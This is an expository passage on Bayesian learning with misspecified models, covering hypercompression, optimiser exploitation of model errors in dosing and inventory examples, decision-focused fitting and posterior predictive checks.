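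After 100 examples, about 40 of them hard, one classifier in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) will have got every hard example right by luck. The list is endless, so there is such a classifier, and the first one stands roughly a trillionth on the list, with a prior probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰. Its error rate in the sample is only about 5%. In logarithms to base 2, the comparison per example is as follows:

| | Cost of a small prior | Cost of errors in the sample | Total |
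|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | almost 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Luckiest classifier | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The luckiest classifier leads by about 0.035 per example, so in large samples the odds in its favour double roughly every 28 examples. On new hard examples, however, it is right only half the time. By the time it loses its lead, another lucky classifier from further down the list has replaced it, so the learner's error rate stays at 25% or more however much data it gets. Other settings raise this figure to just under 25.9%, or to about 36% for a learner that uses only the most probable classifier.

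The data do contain enough information to find c₀. Grünwald and Langford show that a simple alternative gets arbitrarily close to the best error rate. It chooses the classifier c with the lowest value of

observed error rate + √([ln(1/P(c)) + ln m] / 2m)

where P(c) is the prior probability and m the number of examples. For large m, the second term adds about 0.37 to the score of the lucky classifier, which is more than the 0.15 that it gained by luck.

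The result depends on misspecification. If the list of hypotheses were countable and one of them were true, Doob's theorem would guarantee that the posterior converges to it. But the misspecification can be slight, because Grünwald and Langford can make the KL divergence between c₀ and the truth as small as they like. The failure also persists if the best classifier is drawn at random from the learner's prior. With a finite list of N classifiers, they predict poor performance only while the number of examples is below log₂ N.

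Grünwald and Langford put the problem to three Bayesians, and all three proposed the same conversion from classifiers to probabilities, which is evidence against the objection that nobody would model classifiers this way. The process that generates the data is harder to defend as realistic.

### Linear regression with half the points at zero

Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in a standard method. Linear regression predicts a quantity y from covariates x₁ to x_p:

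y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_p x_p + noise

The noise is normally distributed with the same variance σ² for every observation. The number of relevant covariates is unknown, so the learner averages over 51 models, which use the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 50 covariates. The priors on the coefficients and the variance are standard. The prior on the number of covariates puts about 85% of its probability on four or fewer, but a uniform prior gave indistinguishable results.

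To generate an observation, Grünwald and van Ommen toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, y and all the covariates are exactly zero. If it lands tails, they draw each covariate from a standard normal distribution and set y to 0.1 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) plus noise with variance 1/20. In a comparison experiment where the model is correct, they generate every observation the way they do for tails, but with noise variance 1/40.

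In both experiments, the closest model has four covariates with the right coefficients and a variance of 1/40, which in the coin-toss design is the average of 0 and 1/20. Most users would want this model, because it contains the true relationship between y and the covariates, has the smallest squared error in the class, and has a variance that matches that error. Only the assumption of constant noise is false. The points at zero look harmless, since they lie exactly on the surface the learner is trying to find. In the first version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) call them "in-liers", to distinguish them from the outliers that are known to upset regression.

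The results for ordinary Bayes, averaged over 30 runs, were:

| | Model correct | About half the points at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Close to the optimum | About three times the optimum up to 100 observations, then a slow recovery |
| Size of the most probable model | About right | Far too large |
| The learner's estimate of its own squared error | Accurate | Too low |
| Effect of allowing 100 covariates, not 50 | Almost none | Recovery takes much longer |

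Ignoring the covariates and always predicting zero would give a squared error of 0.045, or 1.8 times the optimum of 0.025. The learner did worse than this for the first hundred observations. To measure overconfidence, Grünwald and van Ommen divide the actual expected squared error by the error that the learner expects. This ratio is 1 for the closest model and was above 1 for ordinary Bayes.

Half of the observations carry hardly any information, so even a good method should need about twice as many observations as it does when the model is correct. Ordinary Bayes needed far more, but a posterior with a suitably reduced learning rate came close to this standard on the same data.

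Averaging over models of different sizes doesn't cause the problem. When Grünwald and van Ommen used only the largest model, with all 50 covariates, the posterior again performed badly and then recovered very slowly. The problem also appeared when the covariates were polynomials of a single variable and, on a smaller scale, when the easy points had a little noise. One of the priors they tried worked well when half the points were at zero but failed badly when the proportion was somewhat higher. Fixing the noise variance well above 1/40 also helped. Several methods that are not fully Bayesian, including various forms of cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data.

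Grünwald and van Ommen could experiment only with finite model classes and finite samples, and in those experiments the posterior eventually recovered. It recovered later with 100 covariates than with 50, which suggests that it would never recover with infinitely many, but they don't claim to have proved this. They also concede that they chose the design to cause trouble. They cite a preliminary study by Rianne de Heide in which ordinary Bayes overfitted real data on daily temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London. That is some evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but it doesn't show how common it is.

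### Benign and bad misspecification

The failure depends on whether the model class is convex, meaning that every average of its members' forecasts is also in the class. The class of all possible coins is convex, since any average of chances of heads is itself a chance of heads. A class containing only coins with a 0.4 or 0.6 chance of heads is not convex, because the average of the two, 0.5, is outside the class.

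Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad if some average of hypotheses is closer to the truth in KL divergence than θ* is, and benign otherwise. If a learner allows only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads, misspecification is bad for a fair coin, because averaging the two equally gives exactly 0.5. It is benign for a coin with a 70% chance of heads, because every average lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so none is closer to the truth than 0.6.

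Linear regression with bell-shaped noise is not convex, even though the average of two straight lines is a straight line. The learner averages whole forecasts, and the average of two bell curves with different centres is a wider curve or one with two humps. No single regression model with bell-shaped noise gives such a forecast.

The damage from bad misspecification is sometimes temporary. When only 0.4 and 0.6 are available, the posterior soon puts nearly all its weight on one of them, and the advantage of averaging disappears. The damage lasts longer in a large class, because many bad hypotheses can fit the data about equally well and keep sharing the weight.

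### Barron's bound on the averaged forecast

Suppose that the learner forecasts each observation with its current posterior predictive distribution. The log scores of these averaged forecasts add up to minus the logarithm of the likelihood averaged over the prior. That average includes θ*, with its prior probability π(θ*), and so is at least π(θ*) times the likelihood of θ*. It follows that

total log score of the averaged forecasts ≤ total log score of θ* + log [1/π(θ*)]

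where lower scores are better. If θ* has a prior probability of 1%, the averaged forecasts can never fall behind it by more than 4.6 in total, even after a million observations. This holds whether or not the model is correct.

Grünwald and van Ommen use a more general version that also covers continuous parameters and goes back to the statistician Andrew Barron. It limits the expected gap per observation between the KL divergence of the averaged forecast and that of θ*. In their regression problem, the limit on the total gap is about 3 log n plus a constant, because the closest model has six parameters (five coefficients and a variance). After 100 observations, 3 log n is about 14.

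The bound limits how much worse than θ* the averaged forecast can be, but not how much better. When misspecification is benign, no average of hypotheses has a smaller divergence than θ*, so the averaged forecast must be nearly as good as θ* most of the time. When misspecification is bad, the averaged forecast can have a smaller divergence than θ* at many sample sizes, and the bound can hold while the posterior stays far from θ*. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression: the averaged forecast has a better total log score than θ*, although most of the posterior weight is on hypotheses that are much worse. The name comes from information theory, where a lower log score means that the data take fewer bits to store.

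### How bad hypotheses produce a good averaged forecast

In the regression problem, hypercompression comes about in roughly the following way:

1. After 50 observations, about 25 points are at zero and 25 are noisy. Any model with β₀ near zero fits the points at zero, so a model with about 25 covariates can use its other coefficients to pass close to the noisy points as well.
2. The remaining errors are small, and the learner concludes that the noise variance is well below 1/40.
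3. When all covariates are zero, the coefficients other than β₀ have no effect. The overfitted models therefore agree on a forecast near zero with a small variance, which is nearly perfect for the next point at zero. Halving the standard deviation of such a forecast improves its log score by log 2, or 0.69.
4. At other inputs, the plausible coefficients give widely differing predictions. The averaged forecast is therefore wide, which protects it from a very bad log score at noisy points.

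The averaged forecast is narrow where the true noise is zero and wide where there is noise, which no single model in the class can match. In a run that Grünwald and van Ommen report in detail, the averaged forecast sometimes did a little worse than the closest model on individual points but did much better on the points at zero. Its total log score stayed ahead of the closest model's until about 100 observations, by a margin that would be next to impossible if the model and prior were right. Over the same period, a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior had a very poor log score.

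It may still seem odd that a forecast with such a good log score has such a large squared error. For any single regression model, the two are linked by

expected log score = (expected squared error) / 2σ² + ½ log(2πσ²)

so for a given σ², the model with the better log score also has the smaller squared error. But the averaged forecast is not a member of the class, and the equation doesn't apply to it. Its log score is good because its width is right at zero. Its squared error depends only on its centre, which the overfitted coefficients have moved away from the truth. Someone who needs only probability forecasts scored by log score can therefore use the ordinary posterior safely. Someone who needs point predictions, an estimate of their accuracy, or the coefficients themselves cannot.

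Adding all the averages to the model class makes it convex, but this repair can lead to worse classification, as an example from Grünwald and Langford shows. There are three classifiers, and on each example one of them, chosen at random, is certain to be right. A single coin flip decides whether the other two are both right or both wrong, so each classifier errs a third of the time. The best average gives the three equal weight and has a log score of 0.79 bits, better than the 0.92 of the best single classifier. But its prediction follows the majority, which is wrong whenever those two are wrong, so it errs half the time. A posterior that converged on this average would have found the closest model in the enlarged class but would classify no better than chance.

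A milder problem, which Grünwald and van Ommen call spurious compression, can occur even when the model is correct. The averaged forecast becomes as good as the closest model's, but no better, while the posterior weight stays spread over hypotheses that are individually far from that model. The forecasts are then fine, but statements about which parameter values are plausible mean little.

### A condition that guarantees concentration

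De Blasi and Walker (2012), in *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models*, give a condition under which the posterior of a wrong model does gather around the closest one. It uses the Hellinger distance between two densities f and g, the square root of ∫(√f − √g)². The user covers the model class with balls of a small Hellinger radius, takes the prior probability of each ball, raises it to a power α and adds up the results. The prior must give positive probability to hypotheses nearly as close to the truth as θ*, and the sum

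Σ (prior probability of ball j)^α

must be finite for every α between 0 and ½, with a radius that depends on α. If the model is correct, it is enough for the sum to be finite for one α between 0 and 1, at every radius.

The sum measures how thinly the prior spreads its probability. If N balls share a probability π equally, they contribute N^(1−α) × π^α, which grows with N even though π stays the same. A class always passes if finitely many balls can cover it. Grünwald and van Ommen use this to explain why the posterior eventually recovered in their experiments.

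With infinitely many covariates, the condition provably fails. The number of balls needed to cover the models with p covariates grows exponentially with p, while the prior probability of those models falls only slightly faster than 1/p, so the sum is infinite for small radii. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so its failure removes a guarantee without showing that the posterior goes wrong. The same calculation shows that a similar condition for correct models also fails, yet ordinary Bayes did well in the experiments with a correct model. The failure is therefore only weak evidence of inconsistency. The slower recovery with 100 covariates is stronger evidence.

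A different prior can sometimes meet the condition. De Blasi and Walker consider classes in which the number of balls grows exponentially with the size N of the model, as it does for densities built from a certain family of polynomials. For these classes, the condition holds if the prior probability of models of size N or more falls faster than any exponential function of N.

### When to suspect a failure

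According to Grünwald and Langford, small parametric models and convex classes carry little risk, provided the prior covers the area around θ*. The risk grows when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of observations, or when the user lets the model grow without a firm limit. A prior that falls off slowly with model size adds to the risk because it penalizes overfitted models only slightly.

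Another warning sign is a model that assumes the same noise or error rate everywhere when the data are plainly more predictable in some places than in others. Points that the model fits unusually well deserve as much attention as outliers. They might be exact zeros from an idle sensor, or missing values recorded as zero. Deleting such points is a quick check. In the polynomial version of the experiment, ordinary Bayes performed very well when Grünwald and van Ommen trained it on the noisy points alone.

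The fitted posterior can give further clues. If every model in the class has constant noise but the variance of the averaged forecast changes sharply from one input to another, no single model in the class could produce that forecast. Some variation is normal, since uncertain coefficients widen the forecast at extreme inputs, but it should shrink as data accumulate. A user can also repeat the analysis with a larger model class. In the experiments, doubling the number of covariates made almost no difference when the model was correct and greatly delayed recovery when it was wrong. A preference for ever larger models is harder to interpret. In Shalizi's example of runs of even length, it was a good sign, because the larger models came closer to the truth. The user therefore has to check whether predictions on new data improve as the favoured model grows, using the loss that matters for the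 task.

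## Checking whether the closest model is good enough to act on

When the posterior concentrates on θ*, the learner becomes sure of the model with the best average log score on data like those it has already seen. That model may still be a poor basis for action if the user cares about a kind of error that the log score does not reflect, or if the action leads to situations that the data barely cover. Held-out data can reveal a mismatch between the log score and the user's own loss, but they are little help in situations they do not contain.

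### Tasks that the closest model serves

Grünwald and van Ommen call a task KL-associated with a model class if the closest model is automatically the best member for that task. Squared-error prediction is KL-associated with linear regression that assumes normal noise, the model class used in the experiments with half the points at zero. The closest model also gives a correct figure for its own average squared error, even if the true relationship is not a straight line. But this figure is an average over all inputs, and in those experiments it was wrong at every input.

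Absolute error is not KL-associated with this model class. The best forecast for squared error is the mean, and the best for absolute error is the median. In the earlier example of skewed incomes, the closest bell curve is centred at the mean, and forecasting the mean gives an average absolute error about 12% larger than forecasting the median. A user who cares about absolute error can model the noise with a Laplace distribution, whose log density falls in proportion to the absolute error. Grünwald and van Ommen note that absolute error is then KL-associated, but squared error no longer is. No single fit can serve both when the mean and median differ. Grünwald and van Ommen leave the problem of several unrelated tasks to future work.

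The log score can also give a few observations a large influence. Jewson points out that −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, so removing one outlier or slightly changing the model's tails can change θ* a lot. This sensitivity makes θ* a poor basis for decisions about ordinary cases.

### A closest model that classifies badly

*Gibbs posterior for variable selection in high-dimensional classification and data mining* (Jiang and Tanner, 2008) gives an example in which the closest model makes twice as many errors as another model in its class. Suppose a gauge on a machine reads low (−1), normal (0) or high (1), and the machine has a fault whenever the reading is not normal. The learner uses logistic regression, which models the log odds of a fault as a straight line, α + βx. A straight line cannot be high at both ends and low in the middle, so the model is wrong.

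| Reading | Share of cases | Fault | Probability of a fault, closest model | Probability of a fault, α = −0.7, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12.5% | always | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 75% | never | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 12.5% | always | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The closest model does not use the reading, because the effects of low and high readings on β cancel out. Its average log score is 0.56 (lower is better), compared with 0.61 for the other model, which does badly on low readings. But a user who predicts a fault when its probability exceeds one half will never predict one with the closest model, and will be wrong 25% of the time. With the other model, the user will correctly predict the faults at high readings and be wrong 12.5% of the time.

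More data would only make the learner more certain of the worse classifier. But the user can easily find the problem by comparing the error rates of several classifiers in the model class on held-out cases. Jiang and Tanner's solution is a generalized posterior that uses the classification error in place of the likelihood.

### A dose outside the range of the data

The next example keeps squared error as the measure of fit and changes the situations in which the model has to be accurate. Suppose a clinic has records of patients who took doses of a drug between 0 and 1, spread evenly over that range. The true average benefit of a dose x is

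x − 0.2x²

but the model class contains only straight lines. The best straight-line approximation to x² between 0 and 1 is x − 1/6, so the closest line is

0.8x + 0.033

Its typical error on the old doses is 0.015, and its largest error is 0.033. By most standards this is an excellent fit.

Now suppose an optimiser uses the line to choose any dose from 0 to 10. The line slopes upwards, so the optimiser picks 10. The predicted benefit is 8.0 and the true benefit is −10. The best dose is 2.5, with a benefit of 1.25. How much harm the line does depends on the largest dose that the optimiser may choose:

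| Largest dose allowed | Predicted benefit of the chosen dose | True benefit | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 2.03 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 4.03 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 8.03 | −10 | 1.25 |

The posterior does not reveal how poorly the model predicts at dose 10. If individual benefits vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1, then after a million patients the 95% interval for the average benefit of dose 10 runs from about 8.03 to 8.04. With unlimited data from the old range, it shrinks to a point. The interval reflects uncertainty about which line fits best, but not about whether the relationship is linear. The sandwich correction hardly changes the interval because the misfit on the old doses is small. The KL divergence of the closest model is about 0.011 per patient on the old doses, but it would be about 16,000 per patient at dose 10.

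The clinic could refit the model after seeing the result of the dose, but the first patient would already have been harmed.

Collecting data over the whole range would prevent the disaster but still wouldn't produce the right answer. If the old doses had been spread evenly from 0 to 10, the closest line would be 3.33 − x, and the optimiser would choose a dose of 0, which has no benefit. Every sloping line is highest at one end of the range, so no sloping line can lead the optimiser to the right dose, 2.5.

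### When the inputs change

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) explains why this is serious when the model is misspecified. With enough data, a correct model recovers the true relationship whichever inputs the data come from, but a misspecified model's best-fitting parameter can change with the inputs, as it did when the doses covered a wider range. A standard remedy, proposed by Shimodaira in 2000, is to give more weight to old observations whose inputs will be common in the new situation. This requires some old observations with such inputs, and no patient in the clinic's records took a dose near 10.

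Even when the old data do cover the new inputs, the loss of accuracy can be large. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proves this with a class of only two predictors. In one example, predictor A is off by 0.1 everywhere, while predictor B is exactly right on 96% of the old inputs and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the other 4%. B has a slightly smaller mean squared error on the old data, so a learner with unlimited data chooses B. If all the new cases come from the 4%, B's squared error is almost 25 times A's. In general, the misspecification error can grow by a factor equal to the largest ratio of an input's new frequency to its old frequency.

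Amortila and colleagues propose a method that avoids this growth and needs no information about the new inputs. It compares two predictors only at inputs where their predictions differ substantially. In the example, those inputs are the 4%, where A is clearly better. The method's guarantee assumes that some member of the class is accurate at every input. No straight line comes within 2.4 of the true benefit at every dose from 0 to 10, so the method could not help the clinic.

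### Why optimisation finds the errors

The dose example is an instance of a general argument. Write f(x) for the true value of an action and e(x) for the model's error, so that the model's estimate is f(x) + e(x). Suppose the optimiser picks action a when the best action is b. Then the estimate for a is at least as high as the estimate for b, and rearranging gives

e(a) − e(b) ≥ f(b) − f(a)

The right-hand side is how much worse the chosen action is than the best one. The model can therefore lead to a bad choice only if it overrates the chosen action by at least that much more than it overrates the best one. In the dose example, the model overrates dose 10 by 18.03 and dose 2.5 by 0.78, a difference of 17.25, and dose 10 is 11.25 worse than dose 2.5. The more actions an optimiser can search, the more chances it has to find one that the model greatly overrates.

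A related bias occurs even when the model is correctly specified. If ten options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.5 on average. This bias is called the optimizer's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) attributes to Smith and Winkler (2006). More data reduce the random errors that cause it. A Bayesian with the right prior and likelihood also avoids it on average, because the posterior pulls extreme estimates back by the right amount. That correction depends on the model, so a wrong model may not remove the bias.

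*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that several common safeguards do not prevent a model from overestimating the outcome of the treatment it is used to choose. In its example, the model is accurate and calibrated, past treatments were assigned at random, and the analyst splits the sample. The optimised treatment still has a true outcome of zero, while its predicted outcome is, in some settings, at least three quarters of the best achievable outcome. The model is accurate on average over past treatments but much less accurate on the treatment the optimiser selects.

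### Evidence from agents that plan with learned models

Researchers have studied this problem most directly in model-based reinforcement learning. An agent fits a model of how its actions change its surroundings, usually by maximizing the likelihood of the next observation, and then searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the gap between these two goals "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a model with limited capacity that predicts images. Such a model may learn the large background well and neglect a small moving object, even if only the object matters for control, because the background accounts for more of the error.

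Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that assigned a higher likelihood to data from an expert controller tended to earn more reward, but the researchers found no clear trend when the data covered the whole range of situations.

Lambert and colleagues then took one good model of the cart and altered its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that likelihood cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one here, but not how often ordinary training produces the bad one, since they searched for it deliberately.

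A flawed model can also underrate good actions, even when it is combined with a correct reward function. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, tested agents on a simple video game in which a ship shoots at targets. The agent's model predicted each pixel from a patch of nearby pixels that was too small to get the shape of an explosion right. Talvitie first gave the planner a reward function that recognized every explosion in the real game but not the malformed ones in the model's predictions. The planner therefore predicted no reward for hitting a target, and the agent played badly. Talvitie then trained a reward function on the predicted images, paired with the rewards from the real game. With this reward function and a dynamics model trained on its own predictions, the agent did about as well as one planning with a perfect model.

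*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) also supports this distinction between overall accuracy and usefulness. It compared 55 models of a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers that describe the world are irrelevant to the task. The rank correlation between total prediction error and planning success was only −0.25, but it was −0.84 for error on the six relevant numbers. Two models with almost the same total error succeeded 97% and 37% of the time. Wang and colleagues controlled where most of the models made their errors, so the evidence for a causal link is strong. But they also knew which numbers were relevant, and their attempt to estimate this from a learned model failed.

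Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared how well an agent reached goals in a two-room maze using each of three models. The more accurate models did better for nearby goals. For distant goals, the least accurate model did best by far, and the other two left the agent farther from the goal than random actions did. Because the study tested only three models with one random seed each, it shows only that the ranking can reverse.

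### How far ahead it is safe to plan

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that reversals are almost unavoidable when a model is used to compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions in each situation. Any sufficiently rich set of policies contains a pair that an imperfect model ranks in the wrong order, unless the model ranks all policies exactly as the truth does or rates them all the same. This holds even if every policy in the set is nearly optimal.

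The reversals may be too small to matter, however. Let δ be the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the probabilities that the model and the truth give to any event at the next step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent looks about H steps ahead, the model and the truth cannot both prefer opposite policies by more than about

H² × δ

With δ = 0.001, this is 0.1 for ten steps and 10 for a hundred, out of maximum total rewards of 10 and 100. A short horizon therefore gives some protection. But δ is a worst case over all situations, so a good average log score on old data does not guarantee that it is small.

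Some planners avoid serious exploitation of model errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests that short horizons and replanning at every step are the reason. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a robot planner that searches mainly among actions close to those of its existing policy, which reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. In the dose example, the equivalent precaution is to allow no dose above 1, which gives up some benefit but avoids the disaster.

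### Fitting the model to the decision

Another approach is to fit the model with the decision in mind. In decision-focused learning, the user gives each candidate model to the optimiser, calculates the loss the resulting decision would have caused on past data, and keeps the model with the lowest loss. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares this with fitting by maximum likelihood and then optimising, using examples such as a seller deciding how much stock to order.

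Suppose that demand is uniform between 80 and 120, but the seller assumes an exponential distribution, which has one parameter, its mean. Each unsold item costs 1 and each missed sale costs 9. The best order is then the quantity that covers demand 90% of the time, which is 116. The closest exponential distribution has a mean of 100, and the seller who uses it orders 230. An exponential distribution with a mean of about 50 leads to the best order, although it is badly wrong about average demand. If the cost of a missed sale later falls to 1, the ranking reverses:

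| Cost of a missed sale | Closest model (mean 100) | Model fitted to the first decision (mean 50) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | orders 230, average cost 130 | orders 116, average cost 18 | orders 116, average cost 18 |
| 1 | orders 69, average cost 31 | orders 35, average cost 65 | orders 100, average cost 10 |

The model fitted to the first decision is useful only for that decision. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in their grid world, where the ranking of models with equal total error reversed when the task changed. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes the similar point that a model accurate only for the current task is often acceptable for an agent until the environment changes.

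Elmachtoub and Lam (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove that if the model class contains the truth, fitting by likelihood leads to better decisions in large samples than decision-focused fitting does. Elmachtoub and colleagues extend this analysis to models that are only slightly wrong, where fitting by likelihood can still lead to very bad decisions less often. When the model is clearly wrong, decision-focused fitting leads to better decisions. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) finds that if misspecification is severe relative to the noise, it is better still to use no model and choose the decision with the lowest average loss on past data.

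*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the versions of decision-aware fitting used in reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near an expert's path, which helped when data were scarce but requires knowing a good path in advance. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected reward. This objective also steers the policy away from situations where the model's predictions look unrealistic.

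Under value equivalence, a model must correctly predict future rewards for a chosen set of policies but can be wrong about everything else. MuZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go, plans with a model of this general kind. The guarantee covers only the chosen policies and rewards, so changing the goal may require a new model.

Loss-calibrated inference applies the same thinking to posteriors that are too hard to compute exactly, by choosing the approximation that leads to the best decisions. It normally treats the exact posterior as correct, so it can fix a poor approximation but not a wrong model class.

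Decision-focused learning works for the seller because the seller can calculate from past demand what any order would have cost. The clinic cannot tell from its records what dose 10 would have done to anyone, so it has to estimate the effect with a model, whichever way it fits the line. To judge that dose, the clinic needs data on high doses or knowledge from outside the model, such as evidence that the drug is toxic in large amounts.

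## Testing for a missing truth with the data at hand

A user who cannot collect new data can still check how well the model fits the old data, but the posterior does not provide this check. Bayes' rule divides each hypothesis's prior times likelihood by the total over all hypotheses, so the posterior would be the same if every hypothesis had given the data a probability a million times lower. The Bayes factor, which divides one model's average likelihood by another's, would not change either.

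Suppose the food inspector now allows any infection rate θ between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior, and tests twenty dishes. The first ten are negative, and the last ten, tested with strips from a new packet, are positive. Her model treats the dishes as independent, so the likelihood is θ¹⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰ whatever the order of the results. The posterior is the same as if the positives had been scattered among the negatives. A Bayes factor between two models of this kind does not depend on the order either. For example, the Bayes factor favors a model that fixes the rate at one half over the one with the uniform prior by 3.7 to 1 in every ordering of these results.

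### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with datasets simulated from the fitted model. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) traces the idea to work by Guttman in 1967 and Rubin in 1984. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic T that measures the feature of interest.
2. Draw a value of θ from the posterior.
3. Simulate a dataset of the same size using that θ, and calculate its T.
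4. Repeat the last two steps thousands of times and find the share of simulated datasets whose T is at least as extreme as the real one. This share is the posterior predictive p-value.

For the twenty dishes, two possible statistics are the number of positives and the number of times the result switches between negative and positive:

| Statistic | Real data | Average in simulated data | p-value |
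|---|---|---|---|
| Number of positives | 10 | 10 | 0.56 |
| Number of switches | 1 | 9 | 0.0005 |

Only about one simulated dataset in 1,900 has so few switches, which is a clear warning. The number of positives gives no warning, because the posterior for θ is fitted to it.

A posterior check is therefore least able to reveal a false model when it uses a statistic that the model fits automatically. In *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, Gelman (2013) argues that this is sometimes harmless. In his first example, a single measurement with a known variance of 1 comes out at 500, and the prior for its mean is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100. The posterior p-value is 0.486, although the prior made such a measurement extremely unlikely. Gelman considers this the right answer, because the posterior is centred on 499.95 and the prior has hardly affected it.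 A check against the prior gives a p-value of 0.0000003, which matters to someone who wants to compare models by their average likelihoods.

In Gelman's second example, the check is useless. A dataset should have 1,000 values, but 990 are missing, and the analyst fills them in by simulating from the model. The p-value for the skewness of the completed data will almost certainly be near 0.5, even if the ten real values are clearly skewed, because the analyst is mostly comparing the model with itself. He recommends avoiding statistics that depend heavily on filled-in values.

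When the model is true, posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around 0.5, whereas classical p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Critics say this makes false models harder to reject. Gelman replies that he doesn't want to reject a false model whose predictions fit the data.

A graph can be more useful than a p-value because it can show how to change a model as well as that the model is wrong. Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias, the advantage a party gets from the district boundaries. The usual model assumed that redrawing shifts the bias by a constant amount. When the researchers plotted the data against the model, they saw that earlier bias predicted later bias much more strongly where nobody had redrawn the districts. Redrawing mainly reduced bias, whichever party the bias had favoured.

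A failed check does not always matter. With enough data, an analyst can reject almost any model, so the size and kind of the misfit matter more than the p-value. In *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023) call a model misspecified only if the analyst is unwilling to act as if it were correct, much as people call a clock correct if its errors don't matter for their purposes. In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) admit that they have no rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to act on.

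### Whether the checks are Bayesian

Gelman and Shalizi argue that predictive checks lie outside Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule can lower the probability of one hypothesis only by raising that of others under consideration, but a predictive check can provide evidence against all of them without specifying an alternative. They compare this to physics around 1900, when anomalies such as the orbit of Mercury had revealed problems with Newtonian theory before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

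Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that the checks are necessary but thinks they should end in ordinary Bayesian estimation. He generated 50 points close to a slightly curved line, apart from a few outliers, and fitted a straight line with normal noise. The curvature was visible in a plot. To test for it, he added up how far the two end points lay above the line and subtracted the same measure for the two middle points. The p-value was 0.116, usually too high to reject the straight line. When he fitted a larger model with a term for curvature, the 95% interval for that term ran from 0.20 to 0.26, well above zero.

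Kruschke then searched for a statistic on which the larger model would fail, and found one with a p-value of 0.032, even though that model had generated the data. He concludes that an analyst who notices a pattern should add it to the model and estimate its size. He also suggests that noticing the pattern may itself be Bayesian, since some psychologists describe perception as Bayesian inference over a vast set of possible patterns.

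These results are good evidence against relying on a single statistic, especially one chosen after looking at the data. They are weaker evidence about whether expanding the model is a general solution, because Kruschke's larger model had exactly the form of the process that generated the data. A real analyst may not think of the right term, and would have to check the larger model too.

In their rejoinder, Gelman and Shalizi accept that Kruschke may be right about perception. They think an artificial intelligence analysing data without human help could fit models, and perhaps expand them from a stock of components, but they do not know how it would judge whether simulated and real data differ in a way that matters. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, take a middle position. They keep Bayesian confirmation as the main method of inference but want the analyst to check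 whether the model can support conclusions about the world. All three groups want analysts to check their models, and they disagree mostly about what to call the check and what to do afterwards.

### Forecasts that are too good

The no-hypercompression inequality provides a check that doesn't require a choice of statistic. Suppose the data come from a hypothesis θ in the model class. Write p̄(data) for the likelihood averaged over the prior, and consider the ratio p̄(data) / p(data | θ). Its average over all the datasets that θ could produce is at most

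Σ p(data | θ) × p̄(data) / p(data | θ) = Σ p̄(data) = 1

A positive quantity with an average of at most 1 can reach e^K with a probability of at most e^(−K), a result known as Markov's inequality. The logarithm of the ratio is the lead of the averaged forecasts over θ in total log score. So if θ is drawn from the prior and the data from θ,

P(averaged forecasts beat θ by K or more) ≤ e^(−K)

A lead of 3 has a probability of at most 5%, and a lead of 10 at most one in 22,000.

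Grünwald and van Ommen apply this to their regression experiment with half the points at zero, where hypercompression gave the averaged forecasts a better total log score than the closest model. If the model class had contained the truth, the closest model would have been the truth. By the inequality, the averaged forecasts would then have had a probability below e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion, of leading it by as much as they did at about 90 observations. They conclude that something about the model or prior must be quite wrong.

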